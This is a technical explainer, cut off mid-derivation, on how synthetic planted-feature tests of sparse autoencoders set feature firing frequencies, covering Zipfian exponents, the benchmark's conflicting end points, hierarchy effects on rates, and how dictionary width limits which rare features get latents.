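# Heavy-tailed feature frequencies in synthetic tests of sparse autoencoders

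## How planted-feature tests work and where firing frequency enters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. As a language model processes text, its layers produce activation vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to a single concept. An SAE rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept, and early SAEs trained on small models learned directions for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

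Researchers can't look up the correct directions in a real model, so they also test SAEs on synthetic vectors built from directions they choose, which are called planted features. The SAE receives only the vectors, and the experimenter then compares the directions it learns with the planted ones. The experimenter also has to decide how often each planted feature occurs. Many experimenters give all features the same frequency. Others make a few features common and most of them rare to imitate natural data, and SAEs that do well on equal frequencies often do much worse on this uneven data.

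### The autoencoder and its training loss

SAEs rest on the assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, that a neural network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by a strength. The features can outnumber the dimensions of the vector, which is called superposition. A space of D dimensions has room for only D mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially more fit if they can deviate slightly from a right angle (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024, *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*). These deviations cause interference, in which a strong feature also produces a weak signal along every direction that overlaps with its own. Interference stays manageable as long as only a few features are active at a time.

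The encoder of an SAE turns an activation vector a into a list f of L numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation â of the original vector. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of synthetic data for SAEs, write the two steps as follows:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. The function σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a variant of it. Each of the L units is called a latent. A latent's activation is its entry in f, and its decoder direction is its column of W_dec. The number of latents is the width of the SAE and is normally several times D.

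Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the squared error ‖a − â‖² averaged over many samples. This loss alone does not limit how many latents are active, so something else has to keep f sparse. The older method adds an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the latent activations. Activating a latent then lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than the penalty it adds. The penalty also pulls down the activations of correctly chosen latents, an effect called shrinkage. Instead of a penalty, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each sample and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0, the average number of active latents per sample, at k.

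Later designs modify this scheme. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of samples at once, so one sample may use more latents than another. JumpReLU zeroes every activation below a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs compute the loss on several nested groups of latents, so the first latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones.

In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trace the idea behind SAEs to sparse coding, a method from the 1990s rooted in the study of how biological systems represent sensory information. Sparse coding uses a decoder of the same form but has no encoder. Instead, an algorithm searches for the best sparse f for each vector. An SAE replaces this search with a single pass through the encoder, which takes far less computation but is less exact. O'Neill and colleagues proved that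 an encoder this simple cannot recover every sparse combination of features when there are more features than dimensions.

### Why real models provide no answer key

A low reconstruction loss shows that the latents jointly describe the activations, but not that each latent corresponds to a feature of the model. For a language model, there is no independent list of features to compare the latents against. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that the true number of features is unknown and probably very large, and that the learned directions depend on the particular training data. Repeating the training does not show which latents are features either, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with substantially different directions. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce this problem in *Beyond SAEs*.

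Researchers have therefore relied on indirect measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these measures prove by comparing ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones, all trained on activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In the handicapped SAEs, the encoder or decoder directions stayed at or close to their random starting values. The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which measures how well individual latents detect known concepts. On causal editing, where the experimenter uses latents to make a targeted change to the model, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. Because the handicapped SAEs did about as well, such scores don't show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

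The true features of a real model are unknown, but planted features are known, so researchers can check whether an SAE recovers them. In an early test in 2022, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture reported that a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover the planted directions almost completely. They were slightly surprised, because they had thought it plausible that training would settle on other directions that reconstructed the data equally well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat such data as a lower-bound test, since an SAE that fails when features are linear directions by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence, because real activations may contain structure that nobody has thought to plant.

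### The standard generator

Most published tests generate their data with close variants of one procedure, the Bernoulli generator, named after the statistical term for a biased coin flip.

1. Draw N random directions in D dimensions, with N larger than D, and scale each to length one. These directions d_1 to d_N stay fixed for the whole experiment.
2. For each new sample, flip a separate coin for every feature. Feature i fires with probability p_i, its firing probability.
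3. Draw a positive magnitude c_i for each feature that fires. For all other features c_i is zero.
4. Add up the directions, weighted by their magnitudes: a = Σ c_i d_i. Some generators also add a constant offset.

The experimenter keeps the directions and magnitudes as the answer key. The expected L0 of the data is the sum of all p_i. The following example plants four features in two dimensions and draws two samples.

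| Planted feature | Direction | p_i | Magnitude in sample 1 | Magnitude in sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation vector | | | (2.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.5) |

The probabilities add up to 1.25, so samples contain 1.25 active features on average. The SAE receives only the bottom row. Even if all four directions are known, the first vector is ambiguous, because 2.6 times feature 1 plus 0.8 times feature 2 gives the same vector as the true mixture. Both explanations use two features, so a limit on the number of active latents cannot separate them. An L1 penalty favours the true mixture, because its magnitudes add up to 3 and those of the alternative add up to 3.4. In practice the SAE starts without the directions and needs many samples, with many different combinations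 of features, to find them. These two vectors contain no information about the direction of feature 4, because it fires in neither sample, which happens in 72 per cent of such pairs (0.85 squared).

Published generators differ mainly in steps 2 and 3. Choi and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues draw magnitudes from a log-normal distribution, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a normal distribution cut off at zero. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a fixed minimum plus an exponential draw. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also allow features to fire together more often than they would by chance. They draw correlated normal variables, one per feature, and feature i fires when its variable exceeds a threshold chosen so that this happens with probability p_i. The correlations therefore don't change how often each feature fires.

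O'Neill and colleagues depart further from the scheme by activating exactly K features in every sample. In their unequal-frequency data, the more common features also have larger magnitudes, so a comparison with their equal-frequency data mixes the effects of frequency and magnitude.

### Families of firing probabilities

Step 2 does not specify the values of p_i. Each family of distributions gives a differently shaped curve when the features are sorted from the most common (rank 1) to the rarest (rank N). The table compares the families for 1,000 features. In every family except the constant one, the most common feature fires about a thousand times as often as the rarest.

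| Family | Firing probability at rank i | Share of features that fire less than a tenth as often as the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same p for every feature | 0% |
| Uniformly random | independent draws, all values between p_min and p_max equally likely, then sorted | about 10% |
| Linear decay | a straight line from p_max down to p_min | about 10% |
| Exponential decay | p_max · r^(i−1), with r between 0 and 1 | about 67% |
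| Zipfian (power law) | p_max · i^(−s), here with s = 1 | 99% |

The range of frequencies alone doesn't determine how many features are rare, as the last column shows. Nine in ten features lie within a factor of ten of the most common one under linear decay, but only ten of the 1,000 do under a Zipfian curve over the same range. The Zipf exponent, s, sets how steeply the curve falls, and at s = 0 the curve is flat. Both are named after George Zipf, a linguist who studied this regularity in the word frequencies of books (*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, 2024).

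Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer the constant, uniformly random, linear and Zipfian families in their software. They make the Zipfian family the default because, they argue, concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws. Conjecture's researchers used exponential decay and rescaled all probabilities to keep the average number of active features fixed. Korznikov and colleagues compared a constant probability with a log-uniform distribution, in which the logarithm of p_i is equally likely to fall anywhere between two bounds. Sorted log-uniform draws decay exponentially with rank, apart from random scatter, so the log-uniform distribution belongs in the fourth row of the table.

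The word "uniform" is ambiguous in this literature. Choi and colleagues use "uniform selection" to mean that every feature has the same firing probability, which is the case in their Zipfian family where the exponent is zero. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's software, "uniform random" means that the probabilities are drawn from a uniform distribution, so one feature may fire hundreds of times as often as another. A reader who sees "uniform frequencies" in a description of synthetic data should check the formula. The terms "equal rates" and "uniformly drawn rates" would avoid the confusion.

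### Two exponents for one power law

The exponent of a power law is ambiguous in a similar way. If firing probabilities follow a power law, plotting them against feature rank i gives the curve p ∝ i^(−s). The density of features at firing probability p is also a power law, p^(−γ), but its exponent γ differs from s. Adamic observes in *Zipf, Power-laws, and Pareto* that authors use the names Zipf, Pareto and power law for both ranked and unranked distributions.

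The conversion takes two steps. If p = C · i^(−s), then the number of features at least as common as p is the rank i = (C/p)^(1/s). The density is the rate at which this count changes as p changes, and differentiating gives a quantity proportional to p^(−(1 + 1/s)). Hence

γ = 1 + 1/s and s = 1/(γ − 1).

*Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (2010) derives the relation between the two exponents starting from the ranked curve, and *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) derives it starting from the density. Zipf exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2 correspond to density exponents of 3, 2 and 1.5, so a larger density exponent means a flatter ranked curve. If someone fits a density exponent of γ = 2 and enters it as the Zipf exponent of a generator with 1,000 features, the most common feature will fire a million times as often as the rarest, rather than the thousand times that the fit implies.

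Papers use the same letter for different exponents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write α for the exponent of the ranked curve, whereas *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (2004) uses it for the exponent of the density. Similarly, Choi and colleagues write β for the ranked exponent, while *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* uses it for the density exponent. As γ falls towards 1, s grows without bound and the power law in rank becomes exponential decay, a limiting case that *Rank Distributions* (2017) works out. At γ = 1 the density is proportional to 1/p, which defines the log-uniform distribution, so sorted log-uniform draws look exponential.

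### Why frequency should affect recovery

If an SAE has no latent for feature i, the average squared error rises by roughly p_i times the feature's mean squared magnitude, provided that the feature overlaps little with others. A feature that fires once in 10,000 samples therefore adds a thousandth as much to the loss as an equally strong one that fires once in ten. It also provides fewer training examples, about 100 per million samples instead of 100,000. Vafaii and colleagues show that rare features are also learned more slowly. For an isolated feature, the average gradient on the decoder is proportional to the firing probability, so the same error in direction receives a smaller correction when the feature is rare. They analyse an idealised model of gradient descent with fixed latent activations, one latent for each of N features, and Zipfian frequencies with exponent s. In this model,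 the slowest direction takes at least N^s times as long to learn as the fastest, or 128 times as long for 16,384 features and an exponent of 0.5. Adam, the optimiser used in most SAE training, rescales its updates and reduces the corresponding bound to the square root, about 11.

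## Choosing the frequency distribution and its parameters

Setting the firing probabilities also determines how many examples of each planted feature the SAE will see. Published generators differ widely in the probabilities they use. Conjecture used exponential decay, as did later work on feature-aligned SAEs, a method that trains several SAEs side by side and rewards agreement between them. O'Neill and colleagues tested both equal rates and a Zipfian curve. Two generators from 2026 also use Zipfian curves, with very different parameters.

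The standard version of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, with a Zipf exponent of 0.5, firing probabilities between 0.0005 and 0.4, and an L0 of about 34. They recommend training on 200 million samples. Choi and colleagues also use 768 dimensions but compare 16 settings, combining four feature counts (3,072, 6,144, 9,216 and 12,288) with four Zipf exponents (0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1). They aim for an L0 of 60 and train for five passes over a fixed pool of one million samples.

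An exponent is a poor guide to difficulty without the number of features, the L0 and the number of samples. By exponent alone, the steepest of these 16 settings seems about twice as demanding as the benchmark, but the difference in the number of examples is far larger. The rarest feature in that setting fires about 490 times in the whole pool, while a feature at the benchmark's minimum probability fires 100,000 times in 200 million samples.

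### Evidence for heavy tails

*Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, Decode Research's documentation for the software library that contains the benchmark, states as fact that feature frequencies in real networks follow power laws, but the published evidence is less direct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a review of word frequencies, a theory of neural scaling and *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Choi and colleagues cite the very uneven frequencies of concepts in the web data used to train large models.

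Word counts are the most solid of these, but features do not correspond one-to-one with words. A feature for legal language covers thousands of words, and a single word can activate separate features for its grammar, its topic and its position in the sentence. Word frequencies also add up to one, because each position in a text holds exactly one word, whereas feature frequencies add up to L0, the average number of features active in a sample. In a vocabulary of 3,072 words with a Zipf exponent of 1, the most common word fills 11.6 per cent of positions. Scaling the same curve to an L0 of 60 would require the most common feature to fire in 697 per cent of samples, which is impossible.

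The concept counts that Choi and colleagues cite are closer to feature frequencies, because they concern things a model might represent. But they still measure the training data, and a model may ignore a concept in that data or divide it among several features. The scaling theory assumes a power law to explain how performance improves with size. This is weaker evidence than a measurement, because it shows only that the assumption is useful.

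Latent frequencies in trained SAEs are another kind of evidence. Research on progressive coding, which shortens an SAE's output to its most important latents, reported in 2025 that these frequencies fall with exponents of about 1.0 to 1.2 in the middle ranks and faster in the tail. Latent frequencies can differ from feature frequencies because a latent can merge several features or cover only part of one, and some features have no latent. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation* adds a Zipf-based term to the training loss so that the SAE makes fuller use of its latents. The term reflects how the paper's author expected latents to behave.

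The evidence makes equal rates implausible but does not single out an exponent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument supports power laws in general and would fit an exponent of 1.0 as well as their 0.5. Choi and colleagues write that it is unclear which of their settings best reflects real activations, and they suggest that real activations may be more unbalanced than their synthetic data. For now, it is sensible to test a range of exponents and treat each as an experimental condition. Estimating the true exponent would require a way to count features without an SAE.

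### An exponent and two end points

A power law over a fixed number of features has two free parameters, the exponent and the overall scale. The benchmark specifies three numbers: an exponent of 0.5, a maximum of 0.4 and a minimum of 0.0005. They conflict. If the most common of 16,384 features fires with probability 0.4 and the exponent is 0.5, the rarest fires with probability

0.4 × 16,384^(−0.5) = 0.4 / 128 = 0.0031,

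which is about six times the stated minimum. The small example in Decode Research's documentation has the same problem. It asks for 16 features with an exponent of 1, a maximum of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.01, but a power law that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.031.

These settings cannot all hold at once, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say only that the probabilities are "scaled to lie in" the range. The table shows the consequences for the benchmark of four obvious ways to do this scaling. All the figures are calculated from the published settings, and the last column also accounts for the benchmark's feature hierarchy, which lowers many of the rates.

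| Interpretation | Most common feature | Rarest feature, as specified | L0 before the hierarchy | L0 after the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.5, maximum kept, minimum ignored | 0.4 | 0.0031 | 102 | about 51 |
| Exponent 0.5, minimum kept, maximum ignored | 0.064 | 0.0005 | 16 | about 8 |
| Both end points kept, exponent raised to 0.69 | 0.4 | 0.0005 | 25 | about 18 |
| Exponent 0.5, then stretched and shifted to meet both end points | 0.4 | 0.0005 | 59 | 34 to 35 |

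Only the last row agrees with the published L0 of about 34. The same calculation gives an L0 of about 25 for the 4,096 most common features alone, which matches the figure Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report. Two published averages are weaker evidence than the code would be, but the other three interpretations give values far from the published ones.

The stretch-and-shift rule, often called min-max rescaling, is

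p_i = p_min + (p_max − p_min) · (i^(−s) − N^(−s)) / (1 − N^(−s)).

With the benchmark's numbers, this comes to p_i ≈ 0.4026 · i^(−0.5) − 0.0026. Subtracting the constant barely changes the probabilities of common features but removes most of the probability of rare ones. The result is no longer a power law, and an exponent of 0.5 describes only the common features well. The curve's steepness on logarithmic axes is 0.54 at rank 100, 0.63 at rank 1,000, 1.5 at rank 10,000 and 3.1 at the last rank.

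A curve that steepens towards the end is acceptable in itself, since the latent frequencies of trained SAEs also fall faster in the tail. But it makes comparing results across generators by exponent misleading. An exponent of 0.5 without the rescaling gives a much flatter tail, so the two data sets will differ most in the tail features that we use such a test to study.

### What a feature hierarchy does to the rates

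The benchmark arranges 10,880 of its features in 128 trees to imitate nested concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. The other 5,504 features stand alone. A child can fire only when its parent does, and at most one of four siblings can fire in any sample. The software fills the trees level by level in order of decreasing frequency, so the roots have ranks 1 to 128 and the stand-alone features are the least common.

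Both rules make children rarer than specified, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raise the children's probabilities before sampling. They divide a child's probability by its parent's, which undoes the first rule's effect, then multiply the result by one plus the expected number of competing siblings, which partly offsets the second's. They describe the correction as approximate, and according to Decode Research's documentation, full compensation may be impossible when children exclude each other.

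For example, under the stretch-and-shift rule, the root of one tree, at rank 64, should fire in 4.8 per cent of samples and each of its four children in about 1.8 per cent, or 7.2 per cent in total. But only one child can fire at a time, and only when the root is active, so their total cannot exceed 4.8 per cent, however the sampling is corrected. Each child therefore ends up firing in about 1.2 per cent of samples.

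The losses accumulate from level to level. By a calculation that ignores the benchmark's weak random correlations, features one level below the roots fire on average at about 74 per cent of their specified rates, those two levels below at about 46 per cent, and those three levels below at about 35 per cent. Stand-alone features keep their specified rates. The losses reduce the average L0 from 59 to between 34 and 35.

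The order of the features also changes. The last feature in the last tree, at rank 10,880, has a specified probability of 0.0012 but fires with a probability of about 0.00045, below the stated minimum for the whole benchmark. The feature at rank 10,881 is not in a tree and fires with probability 0.0012. Using rank to sort the benchmark's features by frequency therefore misplaces thousands of them. Counting how often each feature fires in a large sample avoids this error.

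### Fixing the average number of active features

Choi and colleagues start from the L0 they want and leave the end points open. They give each feature a random rank r between 1 and m, the number of planted features, and set

p = min(1, C · r^(−s)).

They choose C so that the values C · r^(−s) add up to 60. This removes the conflict between exponent and end points, since the number of features, the exponent and the L0 determine the whole curve. It also keeps the average number of active features constant across exponents, as long as no value exceeds one. For steep curves, some values exceed one, and the formula caps them at one without adding the lost probability elsewhere.

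For 3,072 features and an exponent of 1, the sum of 1/r over all ranks is 8.607, so C is 60 / 8.607 = 6.97. Before clipping, the first six ranks have values of 6.97, 3.49, 2.32, 1.74, 1.39 and 1.16. Clipping these to 1 makes all six features fire in every sample, while the seventh fires in 99.6 per cent of samples. Clipping removes 11.1 from the sum of the probabilities, which leaves a true L0 of 48.9. The table repeats this calculation for the smallest and largest numbers of features.

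| Planted features | Zipf exponent | Most common feature fires in | Features always on | True L0 | Expected firings of the rarest feature in one million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0 | 2.0% | 0 | 60 | 19,530 |
| 3,072 | 0.5 | 55% | 0 | 60 | 9,900 |
| 3,072 | 0.7 | 100% | 2 | 59.2 | 6,330 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 100% | 6 | 48.9 | 2,270 |
| 12,288 | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 60 | 4,880 |
| 12,288 | 0.5 | 27% | 0 | 60 | 2,460 |
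| 12,288 | 0.7 | 100% | 1 | 59.9 | 1,540 |
| 12,288 | 1 | 100% | 6 | 51.3 | 490 |

Adding features makes each one rarer, even when all are equally common. With 12,288 equally common features, each fires about 4,880 times, which is less often than the rarest of 3,072 features under an exponent of 0.7. Both axes of the experiment therefore change how rare the features are. Adding features also crowds more directions into the same 768 dimensions, so a drop in recovery as the number of features grows has at least two possible causes.

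The change in L0 at an exponent of 1 also complicates the comparison with equal rates. For the four SAE designs with a fixed activation limit, Choi and colleagues try limits of 60, 90 and 120 and report the best result. A limit of 60 matches the data exactly at equal rates. At an exponent of 1, the data contain about 49 active features per sample, so even the lowest limit makes a TopK SAE use about 11 too many latents. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the heavy tail with that of a badly matched limit. Adding a limit of about 49 would separate the two effects.

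If a feature is always on, the decoder offset b_dec can reproduce its average contribution without any latent. The log-normal magnitudes have a spread parameter of 0.25, so the offset can account for about 94 per cent of such a feature's mean squared strength. A latent is needed only for the fluctuation around the average, which contributes as much to the reconstruction loss as a feature that fires in roughly 6.5 per cent of samples. Learning the most common features therefore reduces the loss no more than learning moderately common ones.

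The six features that are always on barely affect an average over all 3,072, but they make up an eighth of the features active in a typical sample. The 100 most common features make up about half. Raising C to 8.83 would restore the L0 to 60, but then eight features would always be on instead of six. It makes more sense to flatten the top of the curve by adding a constant to the rank, a modification of Zipf's law that goes back to the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. For 3,072 features, p = 13.16 / (r + 32) gives an L0 of 60 while the most common feature fires in only 40 per cent of samples. The rarest then fires about 4,240 times per million samples, because if the L0 stays the same, making the most common features less frequent means making others more frequent.

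### Keeping frequency apart from other properties

In many generators, rare features differ from common ones in more than their frequency. The benchmark lowers the mean magnitude linearly from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest, and the reconstruction loss depends on the square of the magnitude. At the specified rates, the most common feature fires 800 times as often as the rarest but contributes about 1,250 times as much squared magnitude. The benchmark therefore mixes the effects of frequency and magnitude, as the unequal-frequency data of O'Neill and colleagues do.

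Features of different frequencies also differ in their position in the hierarchy. The benchmark's most common features are all roots, most of the moderately rare ones are children that fire only alongside a parent, and the rarest third have no parent. SAEs are known to have trouble with parent and child features, sometimes encoding both in a single latent. A plot of recovery against rank in this benchmark therefore mixes the effects of frequency and depth, and a bend near rank 10,880 may have nothing to do with rarity. A version of the benchmark without trees is easy to build and would show whether the hierarchy causes the bend.

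Choi and colleagues avoid both problems. They draw every magnitude from the same distribution and assign the ranks by a random permutation, so they can change the frequencies without changing the directions. The permutation is useful even when the directions are random, because some directions lie closer to their neighbours by chance, and their features are harder to recover at any frequency. If an experimenter reuses the same directions in the same order, the same hard-to-recover features will be rare in every run.

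Scaling all feature frequencies together does not test the effect of the tail. In one of their follow-up experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso multiply every firing probability by a common factor and scale the L0 of the SAEs to match. This shows how SAEs respond to sparser data, but not how they respond to a steeper frequency curve, because the ratio between common and rare features stays the same, apart from side effects of the hierarchy.

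### A procedure for choosing the parameters

These problems all arise because experimenters choose the exponent first and only find out the L0, the rarest feature's count and the number of always-on features afterwards, if at all. It is safer to decide on those three quantities first and then choose the exponent to fit them.

1. **Fix the number of planted features and the L0.** Their ratio gives the mean firing probability. With 4,096 features and an L0 of 20, the mean is 20 / 4,096 = 0.0049.
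2. **Fix how often the rarest feature should fire in the training data.** In one million samples, 1,500 firings correspond to a probability of 0.0015. Below a handful of expected firings, some features will be missing altogether. A feature with three expected firings has a 5 per cent chance of never appearing.
3. **Solve for the exponent.** The mean is here 3.3 times the minimum. For exponents well below 1 this ratio is roughly 1 / (1 − s), and a short numerical search gives the exact value, 0.72 in this case.
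4. **Check the most common feature.** It fires with probability 0.0015 × 4,096^0.72, or about 0.59, which is possible. If the target for the rarest feature were 1,000 firings, the exponent would have to be 0.85 and the most common feature would need a probability of 1.16. The experimenter must then flatten the top of the curve, lower the L0 or accept a less rare minimum.
5. **Shuffle the ranks** against the directions, the magnitudes and any hierarchy, and repeat the experiment with several shuffles.
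6. **Measure the realised frequencies** in a large sample after every clipping, gating and exclusion step. Report the true L0, the firing probabilities of the most common, median and rarest features, and the expected number of firings of the rarest in training.

Comparing several exponents also requires choosing the number of samples for each. If the L0 and the number of samples stay fixed, a steeper curve gives rare features fewer examples and also a smaller share of the loss, which slows their learning. Training on more samples can separate the two effects. With 3,072 features in the recipe of Choi and colleagues, the rarest feature at an exponent of 1 needs 8.6 million samples to fire as often as every feature does in one million samples at equal rates. If recovery is still worse with 8.6 million fresh samples, a shortage of examples cannot be the explanation. Repeating the same million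 samples would not separate the effects, because the rare feature would appear in the same 2,270 mixtures on every pass.

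## Setting the dictionary width: when rare features can appear

A rare feature can fire thousands of times in the training data and still have no latent of its own. If an SAE has fewer latents than there are planted features, some features won't get their own latent, however many samples it is trained on. The width therefore limits how rare a feature can be and still get one.

### The rank cut-off

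Suppose all planted features are independent, orthogonal and equally strong when they fire. One latent can then reproduce one feature but doesn't help reconstruct the others. Leaving out feature i adds p_i times its mean squared magnitude to the expected squared error, as explained above, so an SAE with L latents does best by covering the L most common features. The 10,000th most common feature therefore gets a latent only if the SAE has at least 10,000 latents.

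An SAE could also cover two features with one latent that points halfway between them. This latent captures half of each feature's squared magnitude, so it removes the average of the reconstruction errors that dropping each feature would cause, while a latent for the more common feature removes the larger of the two. Sharing a latent is therefore worse than dropping the rarer feature, unless both fire equally often. If all features fire at the same rate, sharing and dropping give the same error, and so does every choice of which features a narrow SAE drops.

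If magnitudes differ, a strong feature can outrank a more common one. A feature that fires half as often as another but is 1.5 times as strong adds 12.5 per cent more squared error when left out. A sparsity penalty does not change the order. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, set the loss on an active feature at 1 if it has no latent and at λ if it has one. A latent for feature i then reduces the expected loss by p_i(1 − λ), which falls with rank in proportion to p_i.

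The planted features in the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cannot all be orthogonal, but the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is only about 0.15. A latent for the neighbour could reproduce 0.15², or about 2 per cent, of the feature's squared magnitude, so leaving the feature out still adds nearly all of that squared magnitude to the reconstruction error. Overlap matters more near the cut-off, where frequencies barely differ. With an exponent of 0.5, the feature at rank 4,200 fires only 2.4 per cent less often than the one at rank 4,000, so small differences in geometry or training can determine which of them gets a latent. We should therefore expect a gradual transition around rank L.

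Peng and colleagues proved a version of the cut-off that does not require orthogonal features. It applies to any dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its width L, if every sample has the same number of active features and the dictionary allows that many active latents. Such a dictionary recovers every feature whose firing probability exceeds the tail mass, which is the sum of the firing probabilities of all features beyond rank L, by a sufficient factor. For exponents s above 1, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows at least in proportion to L^(1 − 1/s). With s = 2, quadrupling the width only doubles the guaranteed number.

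The guarantee is too weak to help with most synthetic data. With 4,096 latents, 16,384 features and an exponent of 1, the tail accounts for 13.5 per cent of all firings, more than the most common feature, which accounts for 9.7 per cent. Peng and colleagues also ran simulations with 4,096 planted features and exponents from 0.8 to 2.4, in which SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. At an exponent of 1.6, about 95 per cent of the latents in a narrower SAE had a counterpart with similar activations in every wider one. The cut-off predicts this, because a wider dictionary should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

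Feature hierarchies can break the pattern, because a common parent feature can lose its latent as the dictionary grows and regain it later. Peng and colleagues describe a family of three features in which "pet" fires whenever "cat" or "dog" does. If the SAE has one latent for this family, the latent responds to all pets. With two latents, the best solution is one for "pet and cat" and one for "pet and dog", so no latent represents "pet" in general. With three, each feature can have its own latent.

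They observed this in SAEs trained on Google's gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns texts into vectors. With 512 latents, the best latent for words beginning with "a" fired on 88 to 100 per cent of the test words in each of the groups "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best one still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24 to 39 per cent of the words in each of the other groups. With 131,072 latents, it fired on 93 to 100 per cent of each group. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents per sample as the largest one, so it was probably caused by a tight limit on active latents, not by width alone.

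The cut-off also describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find, so it is only an upper limit on what an SAE will learn. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with nested features. None recovered the full set of planted features, and none merged features as theory predicts for the optimum. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their directions were mostly far from the planted ones, and they used about ten times as many active latents as the data had active features. These runs covered only ten of the 165 planned settings.

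### What a good reconstruction can hide

In the ideal case, the share of squared magnitude that an SAE can reconstruct equals the share of all firings that belong to the features it keeps. The following table gives this share for 16,384 planted features. The last column shows how many latents an SAE needs to cover 90 per cent of firings.

| Zipf exponent | 1,024 latents | 4,096 latents | 8,192 latents | Latents needed for 90% of firings |
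|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 25% | 50% | about 14,700 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 71% | about 13,300 |
| 0.7 | 41% | 64% | 80% | about 11,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 87% | 93% | about 5,900 |

An SAE with 4,096 latents misses three quarters of the features in every row. If all features fire at equal rates, it also misses three quarters of the firings, which is an obvious failure. With an exponent of 1, it can still capture 87 per cent of the firings and look successful. Reconstruction therefore becomes a worse guide to how many features are missing as the frequency curve gets steeper.

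The same problem affects wide dictionaries. With an exponent of 1, the rarest quarter of the features accounts for only 2.8 per cent of firings, compared with 13.5 per cent for an exponent of 0.5. At the higher exponent, an SAE with 16,384 latents that learns every feature except the rarest quarter would lose less than three percentage points of explained variance. Differences of that size can easily come from shrinkage or a slightly wrong activation limit.

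The standard benchmark has a stated exponent of 0.5, but the min-max rescaling described above concentrates its firings in the common features more than the table's row for 0.5 indicates. The first 4,096 features account for about 68 per cent of firings as specified, and roughly 73 per cent with the hierarchy, or about 25 of the 34 or so active features per sample. An SAE of the recommended width can therefore reconstruct much more of the benchmark than the exponent suggests.

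The table also helps set the activation limit. A narrow SAE has no latents for the features it leaves out, so in the ideal case it should activate fewer latents per sample than the data have active features. If the data have an L0 of 60 and the SAE has 4,096 latents, the matching limit is 15 at equal rates, 30 at an exponent of 0.5, 39 at 0.7 and 52 at 1. Using a limit of 60 throughout gives the SAE four times as many active latents as it should have at equal rates, but only 15 per cent too many at an exponent of 1.

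### Features that can use many latents

Michaud and colleagues asked what happens when some features can use many latents, instead of the one per feature assumed so far. They consider features that vary in several dimensions, such as a position on a circle, and call them manifolds. Dates and colour codes are possible examples from real embeddings, where Peng and colleagues found that small sets of latents together trace out such shapes. An SAE can approximate a circle crudely with four latents, or divide the circle into ever smaller arcs and give each arc its own latent. When Michaud and colleagues trained L1-penalised SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slowly as they added dozens of latents.

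These extra latents could have covered rarer features. To find out when an SAE would spend them on manifolds instead, Michaud and colleagues adapted a model from the theory of neural scaling. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. If feature i receives n_i latents, the expected loss is the sum of p_i · ℓ(n_i) over all features, where ℓ(n) is the loss on a feature with n latents. They set

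p_i ∝ i^(−(1 + a)) and ℓ(n) ∝ n^(−b),

with a and b both positive. A small b means that additional latents for the same feature bring slow but lasting improvement. The best allocation follows in four steps.

1. At the optimum, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot reduce the loss. The last latent given to each feature must therefore save the same amount, which is proportional to p_i · n_i^(−(1 + b)).
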